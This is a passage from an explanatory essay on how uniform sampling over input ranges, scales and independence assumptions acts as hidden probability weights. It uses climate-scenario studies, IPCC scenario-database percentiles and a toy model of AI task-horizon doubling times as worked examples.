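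Schneider could cite this as evidence that the IPCC's silence had led even specialists to adopt weights that nobody had argued for, while Grübler and Nakicenovic could cite it as evidence that a precise-looking interval rested on an arbitrary choice. Wigley and Raper themselves wanted the assumption investigated and gave a reason to doubt it: some of the high-emissions scenarios imply severe ozone pollution, which governments would probably act to reduce.

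Analysts can weight inputs by probability instead of equally and still search for the inputs that lead to failure. *Uncertainty Analysis of Global Climate Change Projections* (Forest, Webster and colleagues, 2002) used expert judgment to give distributions to eight factors that drive emissions, and used 20th-century observations to constrain three properties of the climate. Researchers at MIT still work this way. *Scenario Discovery for Probabilistic Ensembles of a Coupled Human-Earth System Model* (Morris and Cox, 2024) describes ensembles that give the likelihood of each outcome and that users can also search for the inputs behind it, much as exploratory modelers search theirs.

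### How experts judge the high-emissions scenarios now

Ho and colleagues tested whether experts consider all emissions levels equally likely. In the first of three studies, they divided possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into six ranges and recruited 44 people who built or used emissions scenarios. Each person compared all 15 pairs of ranges and judged how much more likely one was than the other, assuming mild climate policy at best.

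They asked about pairs because people handle direct questions about probability badly. People often start by giving each range in the questionnaire equal odds, so redrawing the ranges changes their answers. Their probabilities also tend to add up to more than 100%. Earlier researchers had found an extreme form of this error among delegates to the 2015 Paris climate talks.

Ho and colleagues dropped six experts whose answers were very inconsistent and estimated a distribution for each of the other 38. The experts' median estimates centered on about 54 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not consider all values in the range equally likely. This is evidence against equal weighting, but it is weaker evidence for any particular set of weights because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the experts may share blind spots.

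The highest-emissions scenarios have lost credibility since 2000. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC still did not assign likelihoods to its scenarios in general, but it considered the likelihood of the highest-emissions ones low because of developments in the energy sector. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had recommended assigning best-estimate probabilities to all scenarios. Lawrence (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, objected that this could make decision-makers overconfident. Both sides had more evidence about emissions trends than two decades earlier, but their positions had hardly changed.

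### Putting odds on climate policy

Rebonato and colleagues estimated probabilities for how hard governments will try to cut emissions. They started from the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton and therefore the tax economists would recommend on it. They then used two methods to build a distribution for the carbon price that governments will in effect impose.

Rebonato and colleagues' first method starts with 5,905 published estimates from 207 papers. Some were absurdly high, and the highest, about $110 million per ton of carbon, implied a tax far larger than the world economy. After such figures were removed or down-weighted, the average was about $157 per ton. Governments have ignored this advice for decades and charge much less, so the researchers shifted the distribution until its average matched an effective current price of $50 to $70, while preserving its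 shape as far as possible.

The second method does not use the economists' advice. It uses maximum entropy, a technique that selects the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond a few stated facts. One fact here is an upper limit on the price, based on the view that the world is unlikely to spend more on cutting emissions than the 8–10% of output it spends on health care. The other is the current carbon price, which is used as the average. The result is an exponential distribution, in which the probability density falls steadily as the price rises.

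They converted each carbon price into a speed of emissions cuts and ran a model of the climate and the economy. The median warming in 2100 was about 2.75°C. The probability of exceeding 3°C was about 35–40%, and the probability of holding warming to 1.5°C was never more than a few percent. (These figures are not directly comparable with Wigley and Raper's, which measure warming from 1990 and assume no climate policy.)

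Rebonato and colleagues find it reassuring that two such different methods gave similar results. But the results are similar partly because both distributions have the same average, which comes from today's carbon price. Someone who expects governments to become far more ambitious would reject that average and therefore both results. However, Rebonato and colleagues report that the results changed relatively little when they halved or almost doubled the permit price.

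### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure like 57% follows from two numbers the analyst chose, although it looks like a measurement. Lempert, Nakicenovic and their co-authors warned that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as an accurate guide to what will happen, regardless of how it was derived.

Probabilists reply that analysts can publish their assumptions and show what happens when they change. Schneider and Mastrandrea ran their model with three published distributions for climate sensitivity and told readers not to take the numbers literally. They put more trust in comparisons, such as their finding that letting greenhouse gas concentrations temporarily overshoot a target significantly raises the chance of dangerous warming, compared with reaching the same final level without overshooting. Such a comparison can hold under all three distributions even when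 the probabilities differ.

The doubling-time forecast can get the same treatment:

| Belief about the doubling time | Probability that AI meets the 24-month deadline |
|---|---|
| Log-normal, median 3.6 months, log standard deviation 0.4 | 57% |
| Same median, log standard deviation 0.2 | 64% |
| Same median, log standard deviation 0.6 | 55% |
| Median 196 days (METR's long-run figure), log standard deviation 0.4 | 10% |
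| The first belief, cut off below 3 and above 12 months | 36% |

Only the belief based on the long-run trend gives a probability below 20%, which would change the agency's decision. With a log standard deviation of 0.4, the probability falls below 20% only if the median doubling time is above about 5.4 months. Officials can discuss whether doubling times are likely to lengthen that much instead of arguing about whether 57% is too precise.

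The drop from 57% to 36% reveals a conflict between the two descriptions of the same input. The log-normal distribution assigns a 32% probability to doubling times under 3 months, which the plausible range of 3 to 12 months excludes. Either the range is too narrow or the distribution assigns too much probability to very fast progress, and an analyst who had written down only the range would have had no reason to notice the problem.

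An analyst who tries several medians without assigning them probabilities has gone back to exploring a range, as critics can point out. But it is now a range of beliefs, and each belief gives a definite probability that people can compare with their own.

A probability forecast can also be compared with what happens. The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI meets the deadline, the 57% forecast scores 0.18 and the 10% forecast scores 0.81. If AI misses it, they score 0.32 and 0.01. One event proves little, but a forecaster whose "60%" events happen 40% of the time can learn to give lower numbers. The statement that AI will meet the deadline if the doubling time is 3.86 months or less gives no such feedback, because it remains true under the model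 whatever the doubling time turns out to be.

Feedback on a forecast for 2100 will come too late to help anyone making decisions today. Shorter-term forecasts are more useful for this, and those about AI have begun to build a record. Wigley and Raper also gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1.2°C for warming between 1990 and 2030, which researchers can check in about four years. A result inside the interval won't show that its width was right, and a result below it would be hard to interpret because the forecast assumed governments would adopt no climate policy.

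## How ranges, scales and independence act as weights

Uniform exploration makes no forecast that anyone could score, but critics argue that spreading runs evenly implies one anyway. Arithmetic can settle part of this dispute.

### Why a share of runs equals a probability

The share of runs is the fraction of an ensemble in which some outcome occurs. Call the whole box B, and call the part of it that produces the outcome R. Evenly spread runs land in each part of the box in proportion to its size, so, apart from sampling noise,

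share of runs = volume of R / volume of B.

With one input, "volume" means length, and with two it means area. If there are k inputs, with ranges from a₁ to b₁, a₂ to b₂ and so on, the volume of the box is

V = (b₁ − a₁) × (b₂ − a₂) × … × (bₖ − aₖ).

Someone who believes that every point in the box is equally likely, and that the truth cannot lie outside it, has a flat probability density of 1/V over the box. For this person, the probability of the outcome is the volume of R times 1/V, which equals the share of runs.

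The person also believes that the inputs are independent, meaning that learning the value of one would not change the probabilities of the others. The height 1/V is the product of the inputs' separate flat densities, 1/(b₁ − a₁), 1/(b₂ − a₂) and so on, and a joint density equals that product only if the inputs are independent.

In *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, Doss-Gollin and Keller (2023) argue that studies sampling inputs from fixed ranges implicitly assume a single probabilistic model in which each input has its own independent uniform distribution. Any such model is almost surely wrong, so they object mainly to analysts leaving the assumption unstated, which prevents anyone from criticizing it.

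When a range, a scale or an assumption of independence gives some input values more influence than others, and nobody has stated that influence as a probability, it is a hidden weight. The toy model of AI progress is simple enough to show how large these weights can be.

### The range

In the toy model, AI meets the 24-month deadline if the doubling time is at most 3.86 months (3.864 with one more digit). If the analyst samples evenly from a to b months, and the threshold lies in that range, the share of runs that meet the deadline is

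(3.864 − a) / (b − a).

For a range of 3 to 12 months, this is 9.6%. Extending the range to 24 months to allow for slower progress lowers it to 4.1%, while ending at 6 months raises it to 28.8%. If the upper end stays at 12 months, starting at 2 months instead of 3 gives 18.6%, and starting at 4 months gives zero.

People usually widen a range to admit that they know less, but widening it to include slower progress lowers the share here, just as evidence of slow progress would lower a probability.

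Sampling uniformly over a range gives zero weight to every value outside it, while the log-normal belief gives some weight to every positive doubling time. That belief puts 32% probability on doubling times below 3 months, and these account for more than half of its 57% chance of meeting the deadline. A range that starts at 3 months excludes all of them, and extra runs cannot correct the omission.

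Climate researchers have had similar trouble with climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, report that most studies that openly stated a starting distribution made it uniform. The most common upper limit seems to have been 10°C, and they find any such limit hard to justify. For comparison, they use a range of 0.37 to 10°C. A uniform distribution over that range gives a 42% probability to a sensitivity above 6°C before considering any observations. Extending the range to 20°C would raise the probability to 71%.

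Annan and Hargreaves had criticized this practice in an earlier paper, whose abstract Curry (2011) reproduces in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. Most recent studies had found a substantial probability of extremely high sensitivity, such as more than 5% for values above 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves examined the assumptions behind those figures and concluded that the popular uniform distribution had unacceptable properties.

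### The scale

The analyst could also have expressed the doubling time as a rate. A range of 3 to 12 months per doubling is the same as a range of 1 to 4 doublings a year. AI needs at least 3.105 doublings a year to meet the deadline. If the analyst spreads the runs evenly over the range of rates, the share that meet the deadline is (4 − 3.105)/3, or 29.8%, about three times the earlier figure.

Sampling uniformly in doublings a year instead of months changes where the runs fall, even though the equation, the deadline and the range stay the same. Doubling times of 3 to 4 months cover one-ninth of the range in months. The same interval is 4 to 3 doublings a year, which is one-third of the range in that unit, so it gets one-third of the runs instead of one-ninth.

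A third analyst might sample log-uniformly, or evenly over the logarithm, which gives each doubling of the quantity equal weight. Then 3 to 6 months gets as many runs as 6 to 12, and 18.3% of runs meet the deadline. A fourth might sample evenly over how many times longer AI's tasks become in a year. That factor goes from 2 to 16 over the same range and must be at least 8.6 to meet the deadline, so 52.8% of runs meet it.

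| Range of doubling times | Even in months per doubling | Log-uniform in months per doubling | Even in doublings per year | Even in growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 28.8% | 36.5% | 44.7% | 61.6% |
| 3 to 12 months | 9.6% | 18.3% | 29.8% | 52.8% |
| 3 to 24 months | 4.1% | 12.2% | 25.6% | 50.7% |

Each of these twelve ensembles is uniform on its own scale, but the share of runs that meet the deadline varies from 4.1% to 61.6% across them.

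The choice of scale can also skew an input that the analyst meant to treat symmetrically. The range of about 12 to 62 hours for the current time horizon extends by the same factor on either side of 27 hours. If the analyst samples it uniformly in hours, 70% of the runs start from a horizon above 27 hours. Log-uniform sampling would put half the runs on each side.

### An old objection to spreading probability evenly

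Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give alternatives equal probabilities if you have no reason to favor any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the name to the economist John Maynard Keynes and the idea to earlier writers, including Laplace. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a set of paradoxes in which the principle gives several answers to the same question.

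The encyclopedia illustrates them with a cube factory, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 1 square foot, and a half-foot side gives a face of a quarter of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The doubling-time example is the same puzzle, with a reciprocal in place of a square or a cube.

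The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to repair the principle by adding the condition that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same probabilities. This works for some pairs of scales. For example, sampling log-uniformly from 3 to 12 months per doubling is identical to sampling log-uniformly from 1 to 4 doublings a year, so both give 18.3%. Anyone who regards these two scales as equally good descriptions therefore has a reason to prefer log-uniform sampling.

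But an analyst could also apply log-uniform sampling to the yearly growth factor. The logarithm of that factor is proportional to doublings per year, so the answer goes back to 29.8%. The analyst first has to decide which descriptions count as equivalent, and can't base that decision on ignorance about AI progress.

Every continuous belief about an input is uniform on some scale. For the log-normal belief, that scale is the percentile, on which a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 50. Sampling percentiles evenly from 0 to 100 reproduces the log-normal distribution exactly, and 57% of the runs meet the deadline. Monte Carlo programs draw their inputs this way. Readers therefore learn little from the word "uniform" unless they know which quantity the analyst sampled evenly.

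The principle is still useful in some cases. The encyclopedia gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where a probability of 1/3 for each seems right and nobody has a rival way to describe the doors. But most model inputs, like the cubes, can be described in more than one way.

### What statisticians found when they tried to be neutral

Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a prior, the probability distribution they give an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. Many use flat or very wide priors, which they call "noninformative", hoping to add no opinion of their own. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, wrote in 1930 that using flat priors to represent ignorance was "fundamentally false and devoid of foundation".

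Lele, who quotes Fisher in *Consequences of Lack of Parameterization Invariance of Non-informative Bayesian Analysis*, tested whether the objection matters in practice. The test used estimates of the number of San Joaquin kit foxes in a part of California from 1983 to 1995, and a standard model in which growth slows as the population rises:

log N(next year) − log N(this year) = a − b × N(this year).

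Here N is the number of foxes, a is the growth rate when there are almost none, and b is how strongly crowding slows growth. Ecologists can also write the model in an algebraically identical form using K = a/b, the population at which growth stops. Lele gave each version a set of commonly used noninformative priors and got quite different forecasts of how low the population might fall. When Lele tried a uniform prior on K, the results were also very sensitive to the prior's upper limit, so the fox study had the range problem as well as the scale problem.

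*Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth and colleagues, 2007) describes a climate model input for how fast ice falls in clouds. A modeler could instead use its inverse, how long ice stays in a cloud, without changing any individual simulation. But sampling evenly over one gives completely different results from sampling evenly over the other. Measuring real ice might not show which to use, because the input is only tenuously connected to the speed of any actual piece of ice.

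Climate sensitivity also has an inverse, the feedback parameter, which is about 3.7 divided by the sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves point out that a distribution uniform in feedback is as valid a way to represent ignorance as one uniform in sensitivity. Over their range, the probability of a sensitivity above 6°C is 2.6% if the distribution is uniform in feedback and 42% if it is uniform in sensitivity.

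Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012) warned in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors* that vague priors on several inputs can produce a highly informative prior on a quantity calculated from them. Kamary and Robert reexamined the same examples in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* and were less concerned, because the conclusions after including the data were stable overall under different priors.

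Their reassurance is reasonable when there are plenty of data, which can overwhelm the prior. When there are few data relative to the number of unknowns, Kass and Wasserman (1996) considered it dangerous to trust any default prior. Uniform exploration is the extreme case because it uses no data unless the analyst later compares the runs with observations. Without that comparison, the weights from the range and the scale are never corrected.

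### Ten inputs and a bell curve

Suppose a model has ten inputs and the analyst samples each one uniformly and independently. The chance that a run keeps every input in the middle 80% of its range is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The other 89% of runs have at least one input near one end of its range and would look unusual to anyone who inspected the inputs.

The output can look quite different from the uniform inputs. Suppose the model adds up ten independent inputs, each sampled uniformly from 0 to 1. The total could be anything from 0 to 10, but 72% of the runs fall between 4 and 6, the middle fifth of the range. With only one input, the middle fifth would hold 20% of the runs. A total below 1 has a probability of 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million runs. The histogram has a peak and two thin tails, so it looks like a forecast, although the analyst entered only twenty end points.

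An extreme total is rare because high values of some inputs usually cancel low values of others. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve if none of them dominates. Wigley and Raper use the theorem in a note to explain why the ends of the IPCC's warming range should be less likely than the middle. They state two of the argument's conditions, that every value in each range is equally likely and that the inputs are added together. The argument also requires the inputs to be largely independent.

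In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes putting a smaller version of this problem to an email list of risk analysts. He asked what they could say about the product of two numbers if one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probabilities, and most of them proposed Monte Carlo with uniform distributions.

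Monte Carlo finds the same limits, but it also implies that values in the middle are more likely. If the two numbers are independent, only 3.8% of runs fall in the lowest tenth of the range from 0.06 to 0.2, and only 1.3% fall in the highest tenth. Ferson could find nothing in the problem to justify this concentration, and as far as anyone knows, the product could be 0.06 every time.

### What independence contributes

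The bell curve disappears if the ten inputs rise and fall in step, for example because they all depend on how much companies invest in AI. The total is then ten times a single uniform input, and one run in ten gives a total below 1, compared with one in 3.6 million when the inputs are independent. Every input covers its whole range evenly in both ensembles. They differ only in whether the inputs are related, which a list of ranges doesn't show.

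Analysts who use probability-weighted Monte Carlo can make the same mistake. In another of Ferson's examples, two inputs have known log-normal distributions. The probability that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 25% if nobody knows how they are related. Setting the correlation to zero doesn't guarantee that they are independent, because inputs can be related in ways that correlation does not measure.

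Ferson found that many analysts routinely assumed independence, often without saying so. Lele thinks they do it for convenience, and objects that independence is a strong assumption to include in something called noninformative. Replacing uniform distributions with carefully chosen ones would therefore remove the hidden weights that come from the range and the scale, but could leave the one that comes from assuming independence.

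### Lists and discarded runs

Some inputs are choices from a list. If each item gets the same number of runs, whoever wrote the list has set the weights. This happened with the emissions scenarios in Wigley and Raper's forecast, and the two researchers describe the resulting changes in the Earth's energy balance as spread rather unevenly. Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that someone who is ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how the alternatives are divided.

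Equal treatment of climate scenarios is still common, according to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026).

Analysts also change the weights when they discard runs, as Lempert and colleagues did in the Safety Valve calculation for runs with implausible populations. Stainforth and colleagues describe excluding a simulation as giving it zero weight. They accept this if, for example, the result comes mainly from a process that the model, by design, cannot represent.

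Discarding runs because of their results also filters the inputs. Suppose the toy modeler samples evenly from 3 to 12 months, then discards every run in which AI takes more than five years to reach the target because that seems implausibly slow. This removes all doubling times above 9.66 months, or 26% of the runs. The share of runs that meet the 24-month deadline rises from 9.6% to 13.0%, although the number that meet it hasn't changed.

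The effect is harder to notice with two inputs. Suppose an analyst samples each independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, then discards the runs in which their sum is more than 1. The share of runs with a first input below 0.5 rises from half to three-quarters. The inputs are also no longer independent, because runs with a high value of one remain only if the other is low. Someone who read "we sampled all inputs uniformly" in the methods section would misunderstand how the inputs are distributed in the remaining runs.

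Filtering can still be sensible. An analyst who throws out a future with 30 billion people in 2050 is using knowledge about what is likely, so the analyst can no longer say that the ensemble contains no judgments about likelihood.

### The reply that sampling is only a search

Exploratory modelers can accept this arithmetic and still deny that they hold the beliefs it describes. They see the spacing of the runs as a plan for searching the box. Similarly, a search party can cross a field in evenly spaced lines to avoid missing a large patch, without claiming that the lost dog is equally likely to be anywhere in the field.

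In lecture slides on climate ensembles, Stainforth warns that a high density of points does not mean a greater probability, and describes the results as a "domain of possibility". Another set of slides, Stainforth (2024), quotes a 2005 paper by Stainforth and colleagues on their own large ensemble. They wrote that the shape of the distribution came from which inputs they varied and which values they tried, and that those choices were "relatively arbitrary".

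Stainforth and colleagues draw a conclusion from the range of their results without using the shape of the distribution. They ran 408 versions of a climate model with doubled carbon dioxide, and the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. They call this range a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty, because further exploration would probably widen it. They see no reason to expect the number of model versions at each point in the range to match the probability of that change in the real world.

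Stark's point that a range alone doesn't justify a flat density has support in philosophy too. Critics of the principle of indifference hold that a completely ignorant person should use an imprecise probability, perhaps the whole interval from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

The reply works for conclusions that don't depend on how many runs fall in each part of the range. One failing run is enough to show that a policy can fail, and the spacing of the runs doesn't move the boundary between success and failure. A doubling time of 3.86 months, a rate of 3.105 doublings a year and a growth factor of 8.6 a year are all the same speed, and in the toy model AI has to progress at least that fast to cross the boundary in every row and column of the table.

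The spacing of runs affects what a search misses. Suppose the analyst can do only ten runs, divides the range from 3 to 24 months into ten equal slices and tries the middle of each. The shortest doubling time tried is 4.05 months, so no run meets the deadline, and the analyst might conclude that AI can't meet it. If the analyst instead divided the same range into ten equal slices of doublings per year, three of the runs would meet the deadline. Any success or failure that a search finds therefore stands regardless of spacing, but a search that finds none may have missed some because of how the runs were spaced.

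The defense that the spacing is only a search plan fails once the analyst starts counting runs. A share of runs, an average over the ensemble, and a ranking based on either all treat the spacing as a set of probabilities. Suppose the agency's regret is 1 unit if it prepares needlessly and 4 if it fails to prepare when it should have. If the analyst samples doubling times of 3 to 12 months evenly in months, the average regret is 0.90 for preparing and 0.38 for waiting, so waiting ranks first. If the analyst samples the same range evenly in doublings per year, the averages are 0.70 and 1.19, and preparing ranks first. An analyst who calls the spacing only a search plan therefore has no basis for recommending either option from these averages.

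Doss-Gollin and Keller go slightly too far in claiming that every quantitative comparison of decisions involves assumptions about the probability of different futures. An option that beats its rivals at every point in the box can be chosen without assuming which points are likely. But neither of the agency's options beats the other everywhere, since preparing is better below 3.86 months and waiting is better above it.

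## What a share of runs does and does not mean

Suppose a study reports that a city's water plan "fails in 30% of futures". The analysts sampled a dozen inputs evenly over their plausible ranges, ran a model 10,000 times, and found a shortage in 3,000 of the runs. If the model is sound, the plan can fail, and its failures take up about 30% of the space of possible inputs, measured on the scales the analysts used. Reading this as a 30% chance of failure assumes that every point in that space is equally likely. Calling the runs "futures" makes it easier to mistake their share for a probability, although they are combinations of inputs that the analysts chose to try.

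The Safety Valve policy failed in 51 of 2,278 runs, or 2.2%, but its team didn't call that share the policy's probability of failure. That probability would have to exceed about 19% to justify switching to another policy, so someone who read the 2.2% as a probability would think Safety Valve had a wide margin of safety. The actual margin depends on how unevenly that person's beliefs are spread over the sampled ranges.

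### How far a probability can stray from a share

A share does limit the probability for anyone who can put a limit on that unevenness. Let s be the share of runs in which an outcome occurs, V the volume of the box, and R the part of the box that produces the outcome. An even spread has a density of 1/V. Suppose a person's own density f is zero outside the box and nowhere more than M times the even density. Then the probability they give the outcome is

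P = ∫ f, taken over R, ≤ (M / V) × volume of R = M × s.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the box, which has a share of 1 − s and so a probability of at most M × (1 − s). Putting the two together,

1 − M × (1 − s) ≤ P ≤ M × s.

M cannot be less than 1, because the density has to add up to 1 over the box. When M is exactly 1, both limits equal s, and the share is the probability. The limits widen quickly after that:

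| Largest density, as a multiple of the even one (M) | Possible probability if the share is 2% | Possible probability if the share is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0 to 2.4% | 16 to 36% |
| 3 | 0 to 6% | 0 to 90% |
| 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 100% |
| 50 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Without any limit on M, a 2% share of failing runs is compatible with any probability of failure from 0 to 100%. A person could be certain that the true values lie in the failing 2% of the box without contradicting the ranges.

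M can be large even when opinions are mild. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to one half of the range of each of ten independent inputs, and 30% to the other half. Their density in each favored half is 1.4 times the uniform density. Where all ten inputs are in their favored halves, the joint density is 1.4^10, or about 29, times the uniform density, so by the formula an outcome that occurs in 2% of runs could have a probability of up to 58%.

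That is too generous, because the density reaches 29 in only one of the 1,024 cells that the halves create. Adding up the cells' probabilities gives a tighter answer. If the failures fill 2% of the box and are in the cells this person thinks most likely, the probability of failure is about 20%. If they are in the least likely cells, it is about 0.04%. The same share can therefore correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 400.

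In the toy model of AI progress, AI met the 24-month deadline in 9.6% of runs when the doubling time was sampled evenly from 3 to 12 months. The log-normal belief centered on 3.6 months, truncated to that range, has a peak about 4.0 times as high as the even density, so the formula limits the probability to at most 38%. The actual probability under this belief is 36%. When doublings per year are sampled evenly instead, the share is 29.8%, but the belief's peak is only 1.4 times as high as the even density, which gives a limit of 43%. Changing the scale changes both s and M, so both limits are valid even though the shares differ.

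The upper limit must also allow for values outside the box. If a person assigns those values a total probability of ε, the limit becomes M × s + ε. Under the log-normal belief without the cutoff, about 33% of the probability lies outside the range and the density inside it peaks at 2.7 times the even density, so the limit is about 58%, compared with an actual probability of 57%.

A share of zero does not rule out failure either. If none of 2,278 independent random runs fails, the failing region could still occupy up to about 0.13% of the box (3 divided by the number of runs, at 95% confidence). For the person with mild views about ten inputs, that region could then have a probability of nearly 4% under the formula.

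For Safety Valve, the 19% threshold is about 8.3 times the 2.2% share. A decision-maker who accepts the team's average regrets, and is sure that no part of the box should get more than 8.3 times its even weight, can keep the policy without estimating anything else. But with ten inputs, even someone with mild views couldn't be sure of that.

### Percentiles in the IPCC's scenario database

Percentiles are also shares of runs. If half the scenarios in a set reach a milestone by 2098, the median year is 2098. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used percentiles for its main findings on cutting emissions. Modeling teams volunteered 2,304 global scenarios to the database behind these figures, and the IPCC used the 1,202 that passed its checks and received an estimate of the warming they would cause.

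The IPCC's *Annex III* to that report calls the distribution of results an "artefact" of the studies that the scenarios came from. Large comparison projects add many scenarios on their own topics to the database, some models contribute far more scenarios than others, and only models in which emissions are cheap to cut reach the lowest targets. The annex therefore warns that medians and percentiles "should not be interpreted in terms of likelihood of outcomes". Slides from the IPCC (2023) repeat that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined", but they recommend a full range of scenarios to people who want to avoid risk.

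The same report also contains percentiles that do express likelihood. To estimate the warming from one scenario, the IPCC used probability-weighted Monte Carlo, running a simple climate model hundreds or thousands of times with settings drawn from distributions that match the scientific evidence. If more than half of those runs keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the scenario goes into a category called C1. The IPCC then reported that the 97 scenarios in C1 cut greenhouse gas emissions by a median of 43% between 2019 and 2030. C1's threshold of more than 50% is a probability, but the median only means that about half of the C1 scenarios teams happened to submit cut emissions by at least 43%.

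Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, measured how much that count matters. One model, REMIND, supplied 41 of the 97 scenarios, and its scenarios cut emissions more slowly in the near term than most others do. Removing them raises the median emissions cut by 2030 from 43% to 50% and lowers the median cut in coal use by 2050 from 95% to 83%. The change in the coal figure is about as large as the gap between the IPCC's medians for 1.5°C and 2°C.

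The year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero is even less stable. The IPCC's reported median is 2098. Removing the model with the second-most scenarios moves it to 2086, removing the largest study moves it to 2084, and removing any one of several others moves it past 2100. Many scenarios in the largest study do not reach net zero this century because of the question it was designed to answer. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero before 2100, so if four more that do not had been submitted, the IPCC would have had no median year this century to report.

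Governments included the 43% median in the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, agreed at the 2022 climate talks. Using it as a benchmark differs from reading it as a probability, but both treat the mix of submissions as more authoritative than it is. The medians were in the summary for policymakers, but the warning about interpreting them was in an annex.

One response is to correct the mix. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, give each scenario i the weight

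w(i) = R(i) × Q(i) / D(i).

R measures how relevant the scenario is to the question, and Q measures how good its modeling is. Both range from 0 to 1. D is at least 1 and grows when a scenario closely resembles others, which stops near-copies from dominating.

When Beath and colleagues reweighted the scenarios to adjust for similarity, the median year of net-zero greenhouse gases in C1 moved from 2098 to 2088. Among only the scenarios that reach net zero, it moved from 2071 to 2068. The median year of net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changed. Readers can trust a figure more if it changes little under reweighting, at least as a description of the database.

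None of the three terms is meant to measure how likely a scenario is, so a weighted median isn't a forecast. The similarity term can even give more weight to less likely scenarios, since it favors unusual ones. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that it could overemphasize technologies "at the boundaries of realism". They also warn that weighting could let people select statistics that suit a preferred story, and that it cannot reveal futures nobody modeled.

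Sognnaes and Peters found that the results depended on whether they weighted models equally or studies equally. Peters had called for scenario probabilities in 2020, so the objection here is not to probabilities as such. In *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, an article from CICERO, where both work, Peters says that the IPCC should focus more on how results depend on assumptions. Sognnaes says that readers cannot interpret a scenario's results without knowing the original study's research question.

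The same problem could recur in the next assessment. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites teams to contribute to a new database for use in that assessment, so the mix of scenarios will again depend on which teams respond.

### What people hear in the word "plausible"

Exploratory modelers rely on a distinction between plausible and probable. An audience that doesn't share it may take "fails in 30% of plausible futures" as a forecast. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested something close to this on 264 native English speakers with university degrees, recruited online.

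Each participant studied diagrams of what might raise or lower monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. Deaths had been 2,989 in August 2021, and the median house price had been £264,244. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones.

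For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £75,000 in the "probable" group, £90,000 in the "plausible" group and £190,000 in the "surprising" group. The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant. For deaths, these two groups did not differ significantly, and the "surprising" group again gave the widest ranges.

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" much alike, but their data support a slightly weaker claim. The two words produced different ranges for house prices. They found no difference for deaths, but that is not evidence that none exists, especially since a few enormous estimates made those answers very noisy. The tests were also one-sided, and with a two-sided test the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would just miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

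The results of a questionnaire at the end were similarly mixed. It asked how well 11 statements, such as "likely to happen", described the word each participant had been given. People in the "surprising" group grouped the statements about probability with those about plausibility, while the other two groups mostly separated them.

The experiment bears only indirectly on shares. It asked people to produce ranges, so it applies most directly to the analysts who choose which ranges to sample. If experts asked for a "plausible range" give one little wider than a probable range, the sampled ranges will be too narrow, and every share will leave out the surprises that exploration was supposed to catch. Asking for surprising values might be an easy correction. The experiment also suggests that readers may take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely". But none of the participants read a model study, few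 were likely to be experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario exercises can take a group several days.

Few other experiments exist. Phadnis (2017) reports that an extensive search found only three on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgment, all with students. Two measured how scenarios affect people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios with forecasts as aids to choosing a fisheries policy and also noted how little research exists. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews to study scenarios defined as the futures in which a policy fails.

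Researchers could easily design a more direct test of whether people infer probabilities from unweighted sets. They could tell one group that "the plan fails in 30% of futures", give another group the same result with the sampled ranges, and ask both how likely failure is. For now, the best evidence comes from how people use these sets. For example, Ho and colleagues described a habit of treating climate scenarios as equally probable.

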